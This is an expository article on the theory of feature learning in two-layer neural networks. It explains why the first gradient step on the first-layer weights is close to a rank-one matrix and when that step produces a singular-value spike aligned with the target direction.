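# How the first gradient steps change the first layer of a wide neural network, and why the change is nearly low-rank

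## The network, the target and the training procedure

A two-layer neural network has two sets of adjustable weights. The first set, a matrix W, turns an input into one number for each hidden neuron. Each neuron applies a simple nonlinear function to its number, and the network's output is the sum of the results, weighted by the second set. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly moving the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The outputs of the hidden neurons are the network's features, and the change in W during training is called feature learning.

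With 1,000 input coordinates and 2,000 neurons, W has two million entries, and one gradient step changes all of them. When the network starts from random weights, the change is very close to a matrix in which every row is a multiple of one vector, so all 2,000 neurons shift along nearly the same line in input space. That vector points, at least partly, towards the function that the network has to learn. Why does the change have almost one direction, and when do more directions appear?

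### The network and its data

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, set up the problem in a form that much later work has kept. Write d for the number of input coordinates, N for the number of neurons (the width) and wⱼ for row j of the N by d matrix W. The network is

f(x) = (1/√N) · Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)

where ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ is the inner product of the neuron's weights with the input, and σ is the activation function, for example ReLU, which is max(t, 0). At the start the entries of W are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, so each row has length close to 1. The second-layer weights aⱼ are Gaussian with variance 1/N, hence of size 1/√N.

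The training data are n pairs of an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ = f⋆(xᵢ) + noise, where f⋆ is the target function. The loss is the squared error, (1/2n) · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Most of the theory is for the proportional limit, where n, d and N go to infinity with fixed ratios. A typical case has a few samples and a few neurons per input coordinate.

The inputs are Gaussian too, with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. This makes the calculations tractable, because the projection of x on any unit vector is a standard Gaussian and projections on perpendicular directions are independent. The input distribution is also the same in every direction, so if W moves towards a particular direction, that direction must come from the labels. Real data do not have this property, but Ba and colleagues expect their results to hold under the weaker condition that the inputs are nearly orthogonal.

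The standard targets depend on the input only through its projections onto one or a few directions. A single-index target has the form f⋆(x) = g(⟨x, β⋆⟩), where β⋆ is an unknown unit vector and the link function g takes one variable. A multi-index target depends on a few such projections. For example, the product of the first two coordinates of a 1,000-dimensional input depends on two directions out of 1,000. Statisticians have studied single-index models for decades, as Wei, Damian and Lee note in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026). A classic case is phase retrieval, the recovery of β⋆ from the absolute values |⟨x, β⋆⟩|.

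With these targets, we can measure feature learning by how far the rows of W have turned towards β⋆. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d is 1,000. An inner product that stays above a fixed positive constant as d grows is therefore strong evidence of learning. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, call this weak recovery. The chance of reaching it by a random guess is exponentially small in d.

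### Singular values, bulk and spike

To say that a matrix has "almost one direction" one needs its singular values. An N by d matrix M sends the unit sphere of input space to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Put differently, M is a sum of rank-one matrices,

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, perpendicular unit vectors uₖ of length N and perpendicular unit vectors vₖ of length d. A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors. It has a single non-zero singular value, and every row is a multiple of v₁.

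Two common measures of the size of M are the operator norm and the Frobenius norm. The operator norm is s₁, the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, or equivalently of the squared entries. The two norms are equal for a rank-one matrix, but for a large random matrix the Frobenius norm is much larger. Most of what follows depends on this difference.

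When N = d = 1,000 and the matrix has Gaussian entries of variance 1/1,000, the million squared entries add up to about 1,000, so the Frobenius norm is about 31.6. The operator norm is only about 2, because the 1,000 singular values are spread between 0 and 2. These values form the bulk. (For other shapes its upper edge is 1 + √(N/d), and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the exact density.) Suppose we add the rank-one matrix 5uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors whose entries are all of similar size. Each entry changes by about 0.005, a sixth of its typical size of 0.032, and the Frobenius norm rises only to 32.0. But the largest singular value jumps from 2 to about 5.2, while the others stay in the bulk. A singular value outside the bulk is called a spike, and the right singular vector of this one points close to v. A change that is small in each weight can therefore still determine the largest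 singular value of the matrix.

### Hermite coefficients and the information exponent

The activation σ and the link g are curved functions, and the results depend on how much of each is linear. With Gaussian inputs the natural way to measure this is to expand them in Hermite polynomials, which begin

H₀(t) = 1, H₁(t) = t, H₂(t) = t² − 1, H₃(t) = t³ − 3t.

For a standard Gaussian z, the average of Hⱼ(z)Hₖ(z) is zero when j and k differ, and k! when they are equal. Any function with a finite mean square under the Gaussian then has an expansion σ(t) = Σₖ cₖHₖ(t), with coefficients cₖ = E[σ(z)Hₖ(z)]/k!. (Some authors divide by √k! instead, which rescales the coefficients but does not affect which of them are zero.) For ReLU the first three take one integral each:

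- c₀ = E[max(z, 0)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, the mean.
- c₁ = E[z · max(z, 0)] = 1/2, since the product is z² on the positive half of the line and zero on the other half.
- c₂ = ½ · E[(z² − 1) · max(z, 0)] = 1/(2√(2π)) ≈ 0.199.

These three terms account for nearly 98 per cent of ReLU's mean square. The coefficient c₁ measures the linear part and equals the function's average slope, which is 1/2 for ReLU because its slope is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Theorists usually subtract the mean from the activation to make c₀ = 0 and shorten the formulas.

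The information exponent of a target is the lowest degree above zero at which its link function has a non-zero Hermite coefficient. ReLU has exponent 1. The functions t² and |t| have exponent 2, because they are symmetric about zero and so have no linear part. The cubic t³ − 3t is H₃ and has exponent 3, but t³ equals H₃ + 3H₁ and has exponent 1, so functions with similar graphs can be very different learning problems.

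The reason is visible in a formula of Ben Arous and colleagues. Let a single neuron with activation g and unit weight vector w fit a target with the same g, and let m = ⟨w, β⋆⟩. Apart from noise, the expected squared error is

2 · Σₖ k! cₖ² (1 − mᵏ).

A random start leaves the neuron near m = 0, where the lowest non-zero term dominates. With information exponent k, the pull towards β⋆ is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. For exponent 1 the pull does not depend on m, so even a neuron uncorrelated with β⋆ moves towards it. For exponent 3 it is proportional to m², which is about 1/d at a random start. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that, when each gradient step uses one new sample, training needs about d samples for exponent 1, d log d for exponent 2, and dᵏ⁻¹ for higher exponents, up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations with d = 3,000, training that started from a correlation of 0.5 converged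 quickly for both t² and t³ − 3t with 500 samples per dimension. From a random start, nearly all the samples were used to find the direction.

The exponent is a property of the target, but the number of samples needed for a given exponent depends on the algorithm. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) warns that the relevant exponent can also change with the algorithm. For example, (t³ − 3t)² has a non-zero coefficient at degree 2, so a learner that squares its labels first has exponent 2 instead of 3. The lowest exponent that any transformation of the labels can reach is called the generative exponent. Wei and colleagues left the labels unchanged but added noise to the gradient dynamics and averaged the weights over time, which reduces the requirement from dᵏ⁻¹ samples to about dᵏᐟ² (with k/2 rounded up).

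### Training one layer at a time

Most of the theory uses a procedure that separates the two layers. The experimenter draws W₀ and a at random, freezes a, and takes one or a few gradient steps on W alone. With learning rate η the first step is W₁ = W₀ + ηG, where row j of G is

aⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) σ′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢ.

Here σ′ is the slope of the activation. Every row is a weighted average of the same n inputs, and the rows differ only in the factor aⱼ and the slopes. If each slope equalled its average c₁, all the rows would be multiples of one vector. Because f(xᵢ) is close to zero at the start, that vector is nearly the label-correlation vector β̂ = Xᵀy/n, which is the average of each input times its label (X has the inputs as its rows). The next section shows how little the variation in the slopes adds.

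The learning rate needs a scale. Ba and colleagues showed that G has both norms of order 1, while W₀ has an operator norm of order 1 and a Frobenius norm of order √N. That leaves a range of sensible choices:

| Learning rate | Size of η | Effect of one step on W |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | order 1 | The change matches W₀ in operator norm, but each weight moves by a small fraction of its size |
| Growing | Nᵅ, with α between 0 and ½ | The change exceeds W₀ in operator norm and is still smaller in Frobenius norm |
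| Largest useful | √N | The change matches W₀ in Frobenius norm, and a typical neuron moves by about its own length |

If η shrinks to zero as N grows, the step makes no difference to the test error in the limit. If η grows faster than √N, the gradient step becomes much larger than the initial weights and the inputs to the neurons grow without bound.

After the gradient steps on W, Ba and colleagues draw a new sample of n pairs and fit the second-layer weights a by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on their size. The test error is the average squared difference between the fitted network and f⋆ on new inputs.

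The regression uses new data because W₁ depends on the inputs that produced it. If the regression reused those inputs, the features σ(W₁x) would depend on x both directly and through W₁, which would make the analysis much harder. With a new sample, W₁ can be treated as a fixed matrix, so the feature vectors of different samples are independent and the tools of random matrix theory apply. Ba and colleagues compare this to pretraining a representation on one dataset and fitting a predictor on another. Freezing a similarly simplifies the analysis, since ridge regression has a single solution with an explicit formula. It also means that when the same regression is run on W₀ and on W₁, any difference in error is due to the change in W.

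The layer-by-layer procedure is less realistic than ordinary training, in which both layers move together and a growing second layer changes the gradient of the first. Ordinary training also reuses the same data many times and runs for thousands of steps, during which the weights can change in ways that the first few steps don't reveal. *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025) studies a two-timescale strategy, the opposite extreme from freezing the second layer, that reduces learning to the training of the feature distribution. The layer-by-layer procedure is best read as an exact account of how training begins, under conditions chosen to make that account possible.

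### What a network with a fixed first layer can learn

The baseline, which skips the gradient step, is a random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random initialization while only the second layer is fitted to data. In the proportional limit, this model does not learn nonlinear targets, even though it has many nonlinear features.

The explanation is Gaussian equivalence. Split the activation into its mean, its linear part and the rest, σ(t) = c₀ + c₁t + r(t), and write c for the root mean square of r(z), which is 0.30 for ReLU. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that one can replace the feature vector σ(W₀x) by

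c₀ + c₁W₀x + c·ζ

where ζ is Gaussian noise independent of x, and get the same training and test errors in the limit. The nonlinear part of every feature turns into noise.

Each remainder r(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) is an exact function of x, but in a regression with only a few samples per dimension the remainders act like independent noise, because they are only weakly correlated with one another. Two random rows of W₀ have an inner product of about 1/√d. The linear parts of their features are correlated to that degree, but the remainders are correlated only through the square and higher powers, at about 1/d. For d = 1,000, these correlations are roughly 0.03 and 0.001. Across the whole matrix, the small correlations between remainders add up to only a shift common to all the features.

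Hu and Lu's proof assumes an odd activation, and ReLU is not odd. In their simulations with ReLU at d = 200 and n = 600, the errors were still very close to those of the linear substitute, so the assumption looks like a limit of the proof technique, as they say themselves.

If the features are linear in x plus noise, so is every prediction made from them. Ba and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that when n, d and N are proportional, no choice of the ridge penalty brings the test error below the mean square of the nonlinear part of f⋆, which is what remains after removing its constant and linear components. For the target ReLU(⟨x, β⋆⟩), the variance is 0.34 and the linear part explains 0.25 of it, so the test error is at least about 27 per cent of the variance. For |⟨x, β⋆⟩|, which has no linear part, the lower bound is the entire variance, and the model does no better than guessing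 the mean. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, likewise describe the nonlinear components of the target as acting like extra label noise. The lower bound also applies to a wide class of kernel methods, which fit a linear predictor on features fixed in advance. Such methods need on the order of d² samples to get below it, a million for d = 1,000, while a single gradient step on W can do so with a number of samples proportional to d, if the learning rate is large enough.

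For ridge regression, *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) extends the equivalence to sample sizes n and widths N that grow as powers of d. The Gaussian substitute then contains higher-degree terms, so the model can learn more than the linear part of the target. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that, with n and N of order d² and a single- or multi-index target, the Gaussian substitute predicts the wrong errors if either the training loss or the test loss is not squared error. They fix this by keeping a few non-Gaussian terms along the target's own directions. These results don't affect the proportional case, on which the linear limit depends.

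### Weights that stay and weights that move

This lower bound applies to kernel methods, including the neural tangent kernel, which once looked like a general theory of wide networks. The neural tangent kernel describes networks without the factor 1/√N in front. Each neuron in such a network contributes about 1/√N to the output, compared with 1/N in the network defined above, which uses the mean-field scaling.

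The 1/√N prefactor determines how far each neuron has to move during training. Suppose training has to change the output by an amount of order 1, and every neuron helps by shifting its own value by δ in the useful direction. Without the prefactor, the N shifts add up to N · (1/√N) · δ = √N·δ, so δ = 1/√N is enough. Each neuron in a wide network then hardly moves, and the network fits its labels with nearly the same random features it started with. With the prefactor, the total is N · (1/N) · δ = δ, so the neurons have to move by an amount of order 1. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, found the same sizes, 1/√N and 1, for the change in each feature after one gradient step. They also proved that, for a broad family of scalings, every stable infinite-width limit in which the function changes during training either learns features or reduces to a kernel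 method, but not both. A limit that learns features must have an output of zero at the start, as the network here does when N is large.

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) had already traced the effect to the scale of the output and named it lazy training. They showed that 1/N is the critical scaling for two-layer networks, and that a larger factor leads to lazy training as the width grows. In their experiments, convolutional networks did worse when trained in the lazy regime, which counts against the idea that lazy training explains the success of deep learning. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) still presents the two scalings as the two main frameworks for training wide networks.

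Ba and colleagues compared the mean-field and tangent-kernel scalings by training networks with d = 512, and ten neurons and ten samples per dimension, on a target made of two ReLU neurons. They trained until the training loss fell below 0.001. Under the mean-field scaling, the neurons moved away from their starting points and lined up with the two target directions. Under the tangent-kernel scaling, they stayed near their starting points, although the training loss was just as low.

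The prefactor allows the weights to move, but how far they move in one step depends on the learning rate η. At constant η, each weight moves by only a small fraction of its size, and Ba and colleagues describe the network after one step as close to the kernel regime. One step changes each feature by about as much as its initial size only when η is of order √N.

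## Why the first gradient step is close to a rank-one matrix

The rows of the first gradient matrix G differ only in the factors aⱼ and the slopes σ′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩), so G would have rank one if the slopes were all equal. Ba and colleagues compare G with the rank-one matrix obtained by replacing each residual yᵢ − f(xᵢ) with the label yᵢ and every slope with the average slope c₁. Replacing the residuals has almost no effect, while replacing the slopes leaves an error that is small in operator norm but not in Frobenius norm.

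### Why the labels set the direction

The output f(x) is 1/√N times the sum of N terms aⱼσ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩). At initialization, each term has size about 1/√N and a random sign, so the terms largely cancel, their sum is of order 1, and f(x) is of order 1/√N. The variance of f(x) over the random initialization is E[σ(z)²]/N, where z is a standard Gaussian. For ReLU with its mean subtracted, this gives a standard deviation of 0.58/√N, or 0.013 for 2,000 neurons. If the target is a single ReLU of the same kind, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.58, about 45 times that of f(x).

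Ba and colleagues show that the part of G that comes from f has an expected Frobenius norm of at most a constant times √(1 + d/n)/√N, which goes to zero in the proportional limit. The operator norm can't exceed the Frobenius norm, so this part is negligible in both norms.

This step depends on the mean-field scaling. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, analysed the first gradient under both scalings. Under the tangent-kernel scaling, the initial output is as large as the labels, so the gradient follows the residuals, and the labels alone give the wrong direction. They checked this on a noisy sigmoid target with a ReLU network, averaging over 500 draws of the data and weights. Under the mean-field scaling, the leading singular vector of the gradient lined up with both Xᵀy and the same product formed from the residuals. Under the tangent-kernel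 scaling, it lined up only with the residual product. They conclude that the direction predicted by Moniri and colleagues is wrong for the tangent-kernel scaling. But Moniri and colleagues use the mean-field scaling, since they give aⱼ variance 1/N and keep the factor 1/√N, and under that scaling the labels are a good substitute for the residuals.

The choice of loss matters less. For a loss other than squared error, its derivative with respect to the output replaces the residual, and Ba and colleagues note that their bounds on G carry over to any differentiable loss with a Lipschitz derivative, such as the logistic loss. In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) train on the correlation between outputs and labels, so the output enters the gradient only through one overall sign.

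### Splitting the slope

As before, the activation is σ(t) = c₀ + c₁t + r(t), where r is the nonlinear remainder, so the slope of σ is σ′(t) = c₁ + r′(t). Since ⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩ is nearly a standard Gaussian, r′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩) averages to nearly zero. For ReLU, c₁ is 1/2, and r′ is +1/2 on samples where the neuron is active and −1/2 on the others.

With labels in place of residuals, row j splits into two terms:

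c₁aⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ + aⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ r′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢ.

The sum in the first term is the label-correlation vector β̂, which does not depend on j. Stacking the rows gives

G ≈ c₁ a β̂ᵀ + B,

where a is the column of second-layer weights and B collects the second terms. The matrix c₁aβ̂ᵀ is the outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one exactly.

In this part of the change, every neuron receives the same vector β̂, scaled by its own second-layer weight aⱼ. About half of the aⱼ are negative, so half of the neurons move towards β̂ and half move away from it. Both movements change the output in the same direction, because a neuron with a negative aⱼ raises the output when its own value falls. To first order, the total change in f(x) is η(c₁²/√N) · Σⱼ aⱼ² · ⟨β̂, x⟩. Because the aⱼ are Gaussian, some neurons hardly move, and in a layer of 2,000 neurons, the one with the largest |aⱼ| moves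 more than three times as far as a typical one.

How much does β̂ have to do with the target? For a single-index target, the average of yx over the Gaussian distribution is c⋆₁β⋆, where c⋆₁ is the first Hermite coefficient of the link function. A finite batch adds noise in all d directions. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, computed the resulting length:

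‖β̂‖² ≈ c⋆₁² + (d/n) · E[y²].

The first term is signal and the second is noise, so the cosine between β̂ and β⋆ is |c⋆₁|/‖β̂‖, as Moniri and colleagues state. This cosine tends to 1 when n is much larger than d. For a sum of several single-index functions with perpendicular directions, Moniri and Hassani show that β̂ estimates one combination of those directions, weighted by their first Hermite coefficients. A target with two directions therefore still produces a rank-one step, along their weighted combination.

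### A case small enough to do by hand

Take four inputs in the plane, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let each label be 1 plus the first coordinate. The labels are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and

β̂ = ¼ · [2·(1, 1) + 2·(1, −1)] = (1, 0),

which is the direction in which the label increases. Take four ReLU neurons whose weights point right, up, down and left. Give each one the second-layer weight 1/2, and set the network's output to zero. The neuron that points up is active for (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so its row of G is ½ · ¼ · 2·(1, 1) = (¼, ¼). The other rows follow in the same way.

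| Neuron's weights | Row of G | Rank-one part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (½, 0) | (¼, 0) | (¼, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (¼, ¼) | (¼, 0) | (0, ¼) |
| (0, −1) | (¼, −¼) | (¼, 0) | (0, −¼) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (¼, 0) | (−¼, 0) |

The four rows of G are all different, and one is zero, but they all have the same rank-one part. Their remainders point in four different directions and add up to zero.

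The squared entries of each matrix sum to 4/16, so both have Frobenius norm 1/2. The rank-one part has a single nonzero singular value of 1/2, while the remainder has two, each equal to 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.35. In d dimensions, with all corners of the cube as inputs and 2d neurons along the positive and negative axes, both Frobenius norms are still 1/2, but the remainder has d equal singular values of 1/(2√d). For d = 1,000, each of these is about 0.016, compared with 0.5 for the rank-one part.

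The remainder in this example comes from the average label, which is 1. It moves each neuron along its own initial weights by an amount proportional to that average. For Gaussian inputs, this term in row j is 2c₂E[y]aⱼwⱼ, which disappears if the labels have mean zero. A finite batch also adds to the remainder, because each neuron is active for a random subset of the samples and its average of yᵢxᵢ therefore differs slightly from the other neurons' averages. This batch effect dominates the remainder in the proportional limit when the labels have mean zero.

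### The size of the remainder in operator norm

To bound the operator norm of B, Ba and colleagues write it as a product of matrices,

B = (1/n) · diag(a) · R · diag(y) · X,

where R is the N by n matrix with entries r′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩), and diag(a) and diag(y) are diagonal matrices with the second-layer weights and the labels on the diagonal. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. With high probability, and up to constants, these are as follows.

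| Factor | Operator norm in the proportional limit |
|---|---|
| diag(a) | its largest entry, at most log n / √N |
| R | √n + √N |
| diag(y) | its largest entry, at most log n |
| X | √n + √d |

When n, N and d are proportional, the product of the norms of R and X is of order n, which cancels the factor 1/n and leaves log² n / √N. The rank-one part has norm c₁‖a‖‖β̂‖, which is of order 1, so the remainder is smaller by a factor of about √N, ignoring logarithms.

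The argument depends on the operator norm of R. R and the constant matrix whose entries all equal c₁ both have entries of order 1. But the constant matrix has operator norm c₁√(Nn), which is of order N, while the operator norm of R is of order √N because its entries have mean zero and are almost uncorrelated. The same holds for the rows of B. Cui and colleagues cite a lemma from *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) showing that these rows are nearly perpendicular to each other and have a vanishing overlap with the target direction.

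The rows of B are nearly perpendicular to one another, so no single direction contains much of their total squared length. For a unit vector v, the squared length of Bv is the sum of the squared inner products of v with the N rows. Each row has squared length of about 1/N, and only about 1/d of that lies along v, so the sum is about N · (1/N) · (1/d) = 1/d. The rows of c₁aβ̂ᵀ are all parallel to β̂, so when v = β̂ each row contributes its full squared length and the sum is of order 1.

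Ba and colleagues state the result as their Proposition 2. In the notation used here, there are constants c and C such that, for all large n, d and N,

‖G − c₁aβ̂ᵀ‖ ≤ C · (log² n / √n) · ‖G‖

in operator norm, with probability at least 1 − n·exp(−c·log² n). The proposition assumes the proportional limit, Gaussian inputs, Gaussian initial weights, and an activation with mean zero, c₁ ≠ 0 and three bounded derivatives. The full version of the paper allows any Lipschitz target, so the labels need not come from a single-index model.

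The bound is useful only for large n, because the proof needs log² n / √n to be below 1/2, which first happens at about 58,000 samples. At n = 2,000 the ratio is 1.3, and the inequality would give no useful guarantee even with C = 1. The logarithms come from bounding every label by the largest label and every second-layer weight by the largest weight, so the bound overstates the error in a typical run.

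ReLU does not satisfy the smoothness condition, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Sonthalia and colleagues show that when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in the others, the ReLU version of R can have an operator norm of order n, so the remainder is no longer small. Their result does not cover inputs that vary equally in all directions, and Ba and colleagues' simulations with ReLU agree with their own theory.

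Sonthalia and colleagues don't require the initial weights to be random, only that the rows of W₀ have length 1 and are independent of the inputs. But the neurons need to start far apart, because the error bound grows with the operator norm of W₀. If all the neurons started at the same point, that norm would be √N and all the rows of R would be equal. B would then also be a rank-one matrix, as large as c₁aβ̂ᵀ but pointing in a different direction.

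### Why the Frobenius norm says something different

The remainder is not small in Frobenius norm. Row j of B is aⱼ times an average of n vectors yᵢr′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩)xᵢ, which point in nearly independent directions and have squared length of about d · E[r′²] · E[y²]. Averaging n of them divides the squared length by n. The squares of the aⱼ sum to about 1, so

‖B‖²_F ≈ (d/n) · E[r′²] · E[y²].

Cui and colleagues derive the same size for odd activations, for which the term from the average label vanishes. That term also vanishes for ReLU when the labels have mean zero. In the proportional limit, d/n is fixed, so B and the rank-one part have Frobenius norms of the same order.

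In an example with d = 1,000, N = 2,000, ReLU neurons, and the noiseless target ReLU(⟨x, β⋆⟩) − 0.399, the labels have mean zero, c₁ = c⋆₁ = 1/2, E[y²] = 0.341, and E[r′²] = 1/4. The two formulas then give the following values.

| Samples n | Norm of c₁aβ̂ᵀ | Frobenius norm of B | Share of B in the squared change | Cosine between β̂ and β⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 42% | 0.52 |
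| 2,000 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 29% | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 11% | 0.94 |

At n = 2,000, replacing G by its rank-one part loses 29 per cent of the sum of the squared entries. No single direction accounts for much of this loss. The remainder B has 1,000 singular values and a Frobenius norm of 0.21, so the root mean square of its singular values is 0.0065. The largest is near 0.03 by a rough estimate, about a tenth of the rank-one part's singular value of 0.32.

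"Low-rank" therefore means that the change has one dominant direction, though a meaningful part of the change lies outside it. The stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared operator norm, is 1 for a rank-one matrix and grows as more of the matrix lies outside its leading direction. In the example, it is about 1.4 for G and 343 for the initial weights W₀, although both matrices have an exact rank of 1,000.

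Whether the remainder B matters depends on the learning rate η. With a constant η, ηB has an operator norm of order 1/√N and is negligible next to W₀, whose norm here is 2.4. Whether the rank-one term η · c₁aβ̂ᵀ stands out from W₀ depends on η and on the ratios of n, d and N. With η of order √N, the remainder becomes comparable to W₀ in operator norm, and Moniri and Hassani point out that one can no longer drop it. Even then, it behaves like independent noise, raising the variance of the initial weights without adding a direction.

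### The rank bound from the batch size

The term "low-rank gradients" also refers to a different and much simpler fact. Each input contributes one outer product to the gradient, of the vector that enters the layer and the error signal that comes back to it, so the gradient over n inputs has rank at most n. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Backward Lens* for the weight matrices of language models, where the inputs are the tokens of a prompt. A short prompt therefore changes a matrix with thousands of rows only within the span of a few vectors, and Katz and colleagues use those vectors to interpret the change.

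The bound also holds for G, which is a sum with one term per sample, each a column of length N times xᵢᵀ. But the bound is weak in the proportional limit. With 500 samples it limits the rank of G to 500, and with 2,000 samples it has no effect, because a matrix with 1,000 columns cannot have a rank above 1,000. It also doesn't limit the sizes of the singular values, which could all be equal.

The two statements differ most when the batch is a single sample. G then has rank exactly one, and each of its rows is a multiple of x₁, a random vector whose cosine with β⋆ is about 1/√d. With ReLU, about half of the neurons are inactive for x₁ and do not move. The approximation c₁aβ̂ᵀ is therefore poor, because under it every neuron moves half a step, while under the true gradient the active neurons move a full step and the rest stay still. The bound of Katz and colleagues is tightest in this case,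 and Proposition 2 does not apply. As the batch grows, the exact rank of G rises from 1 to 1,000, but the approximation by one direction improves, and that direction aligns more closely with the target.

### When the activation has no linear part

Everything above requires c₁ ≠ 0. With an activation such as |t| or t², which has no linear part, the rank-one part vanishes, and G consists of the remainder and the small contribution from the network's output. The operator norm of G is then of order 1/√N, up to logarithms, so a step with constant η does not change the leading singular values of W.

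Each neuron still moves, but in its own direction. With σ(t) = |t|, row j is aⱼ times the average of yᵢ · sign(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩) · xᵢ, and the signs differ from neuron to neuron. The second Hermite coefficients can still pull neuron j weakly towards β⋆, in proportion to the small initial overlap ⟨wⱼ, β⋆⟩, but this pull is too small to see above the noise from a batch of order d. Much larger batches make such higher-order terms visible.

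A target with c⋆₁ = 0 causes a different failure. The rank-one part remains, with norm c₁√((d/n) · E[y²]), and the neurons still move along a common vector. But β̂ is now pure noise, and its cosine with β⋆ tends to zero. The singular values alone do not distinguish this case from successful learning. Ba and colleagues proved that, for odd activations and constant η, the step lowers the test error of the subsequent ridge regression by a non-vanishing amount if c₁ and c⋆₁ are both non-zero, and that this reduction tends to zero if either is zero.

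## One step at a constant learning rate: a single spike that learns the linear part

With a constant learning rate η, the first step adds the rank-one matrix ηc₁aβ̂ᵀ to W₀, plus a remainder whose operator norm goes to zero. The singular values of W₀ form a bulk that reaches 1 + √(N/d). Theorem 3 of Ba and colleagues gives the exact condition, in the proportional limit, under which the rank-one matrix produces a singular value above that bulk.

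### Strength, position and direction of the spike

The length of a is close to 1, so the single singular value of the added matrix is

θ₁ = c₁η‖β̂‖ = c₁η · √(c⋆₁² + (d/n) · E[y²]).

The part of it that lies along the target direction β⋆ is θ₂ = c₁c⋆₁η, and θ₂/θ₁ is therefore the cosine between β̂ and β⋆. (The printed theorem has the mean square of the target where E[y²] stands here. Its proof adds the variance of the label noise, which E[y²] includes.)

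If θ₁ is greater than (N/d)^¼, the largest singular value s₁ of W₁ and its right singular vector v₁ satisfy

s₁² → (N/d + θ₁²) · (1 + 1/θ₁²)

⟨v₁, β⋆⟩² → (θ₂²/θ₁²) · [1 − (N/d + θ₁²) / (θ₁²(1 + θ₁²))].

If θ₁ is at or below that threshold, s₁ tends to the bulk edge and the overlap with β⋆ tends to zero. Whether or not θ₁ exceeds the threshold, every singular value after the first changes by a vanishing amount, so the bulk keeps its shape.

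W₀ maps a typical unit vector to a vector of squared length N/d. For the unit vector along β̂, the step adds θ₁a to this output. Since θ₁a is nearly perpendicular to W₀'s output, the squared length becomes N/d + θ₁². The top singular vector is stretched slightly more than β̂, because it also leans towards directions that W₀ stretches more than usual. This accounts for the factor 1 + 1/θ₁² in the formula for s₁.

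The overlap formula is a product of two squared cosines. The first, θ₂²/θ₁², is between β̂ and β⋆, and it is below 1 because the batch is finite. The second, in square brackets, is between v₁ and β̂, and it is below 1 because W₀ is random. More data can bring only the first factor to 1, and a larger learning rate can increase only the second.

### Why there is a threshold

A weak step leaves no trace in the leading singular vector v₁, which is the direction that the matrix stretches most. With N = d, W₀ stretches a typical direction by a factor of 1 and its most-stretched direction by a factor of 2. A weak step raises the stretch along β̂ only slightly above 1, so v₁ is still a random direction unrelated to the target. Above a critical strength, v₁ begins to align with the direction of the step, and their overlap grows continuously from zero. Probabilists call this the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché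 transition, after three mathematicians who described it in 2005 for sample covariance matrices.

The exponent ¼ comes out of the proof. W₁ᵀW₁ equals W₀ᵀW₀ plus a correction built from only two vectors, β̂ and W₀ᵀa, so the search for a new eigenvalue reduces to setting a 2 by 2 determinant to zero. The entries of that determinant involve β̂, a and W₀, which are independent of one another, and they settle to fixed values as d grows. What remains is one equation for the squared position z of the spike,

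(1/N) · Σₖ λₖ/(z − λₖ) = 1/θ₁²,

where λ₁, …, λ_N are the eigenvalues of W₀W₀ᵀ. For very large z the left side is close to zero. It rises as z comes down towards the bulk, but it stops at √(d/N) when z reaches the edge, because few eigenvalues lie close to the edge. The equation therefore has a solution only if 1/θ₁² is smaller than √(d/N), which is the condition θ₁ > (N/d)^¼.

The classical theory gives the overlap of v₁ with the added direction, here β̂. Ba and colleagues point out that the overlap with β⋆ does not follow directly, because β̂ mixes β⋆ with sampling noise. They checked their formula on networks with d = 2,048, N = 2d, tanh neurons and a tanh target, and the measured overlaps closely matched the predicted curves across a range of learning rates and sample sizes.

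*Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) extends the split into a spike and a bulk from a single Gaussian input distribution to mixtures of Gaussians, in which the data form several clusters. The proof treats the input matrix as a stack of Gaussian blocks and bounds each factor of the remainder in turn.

### A worked example: more data, a smaller spike and a better aim

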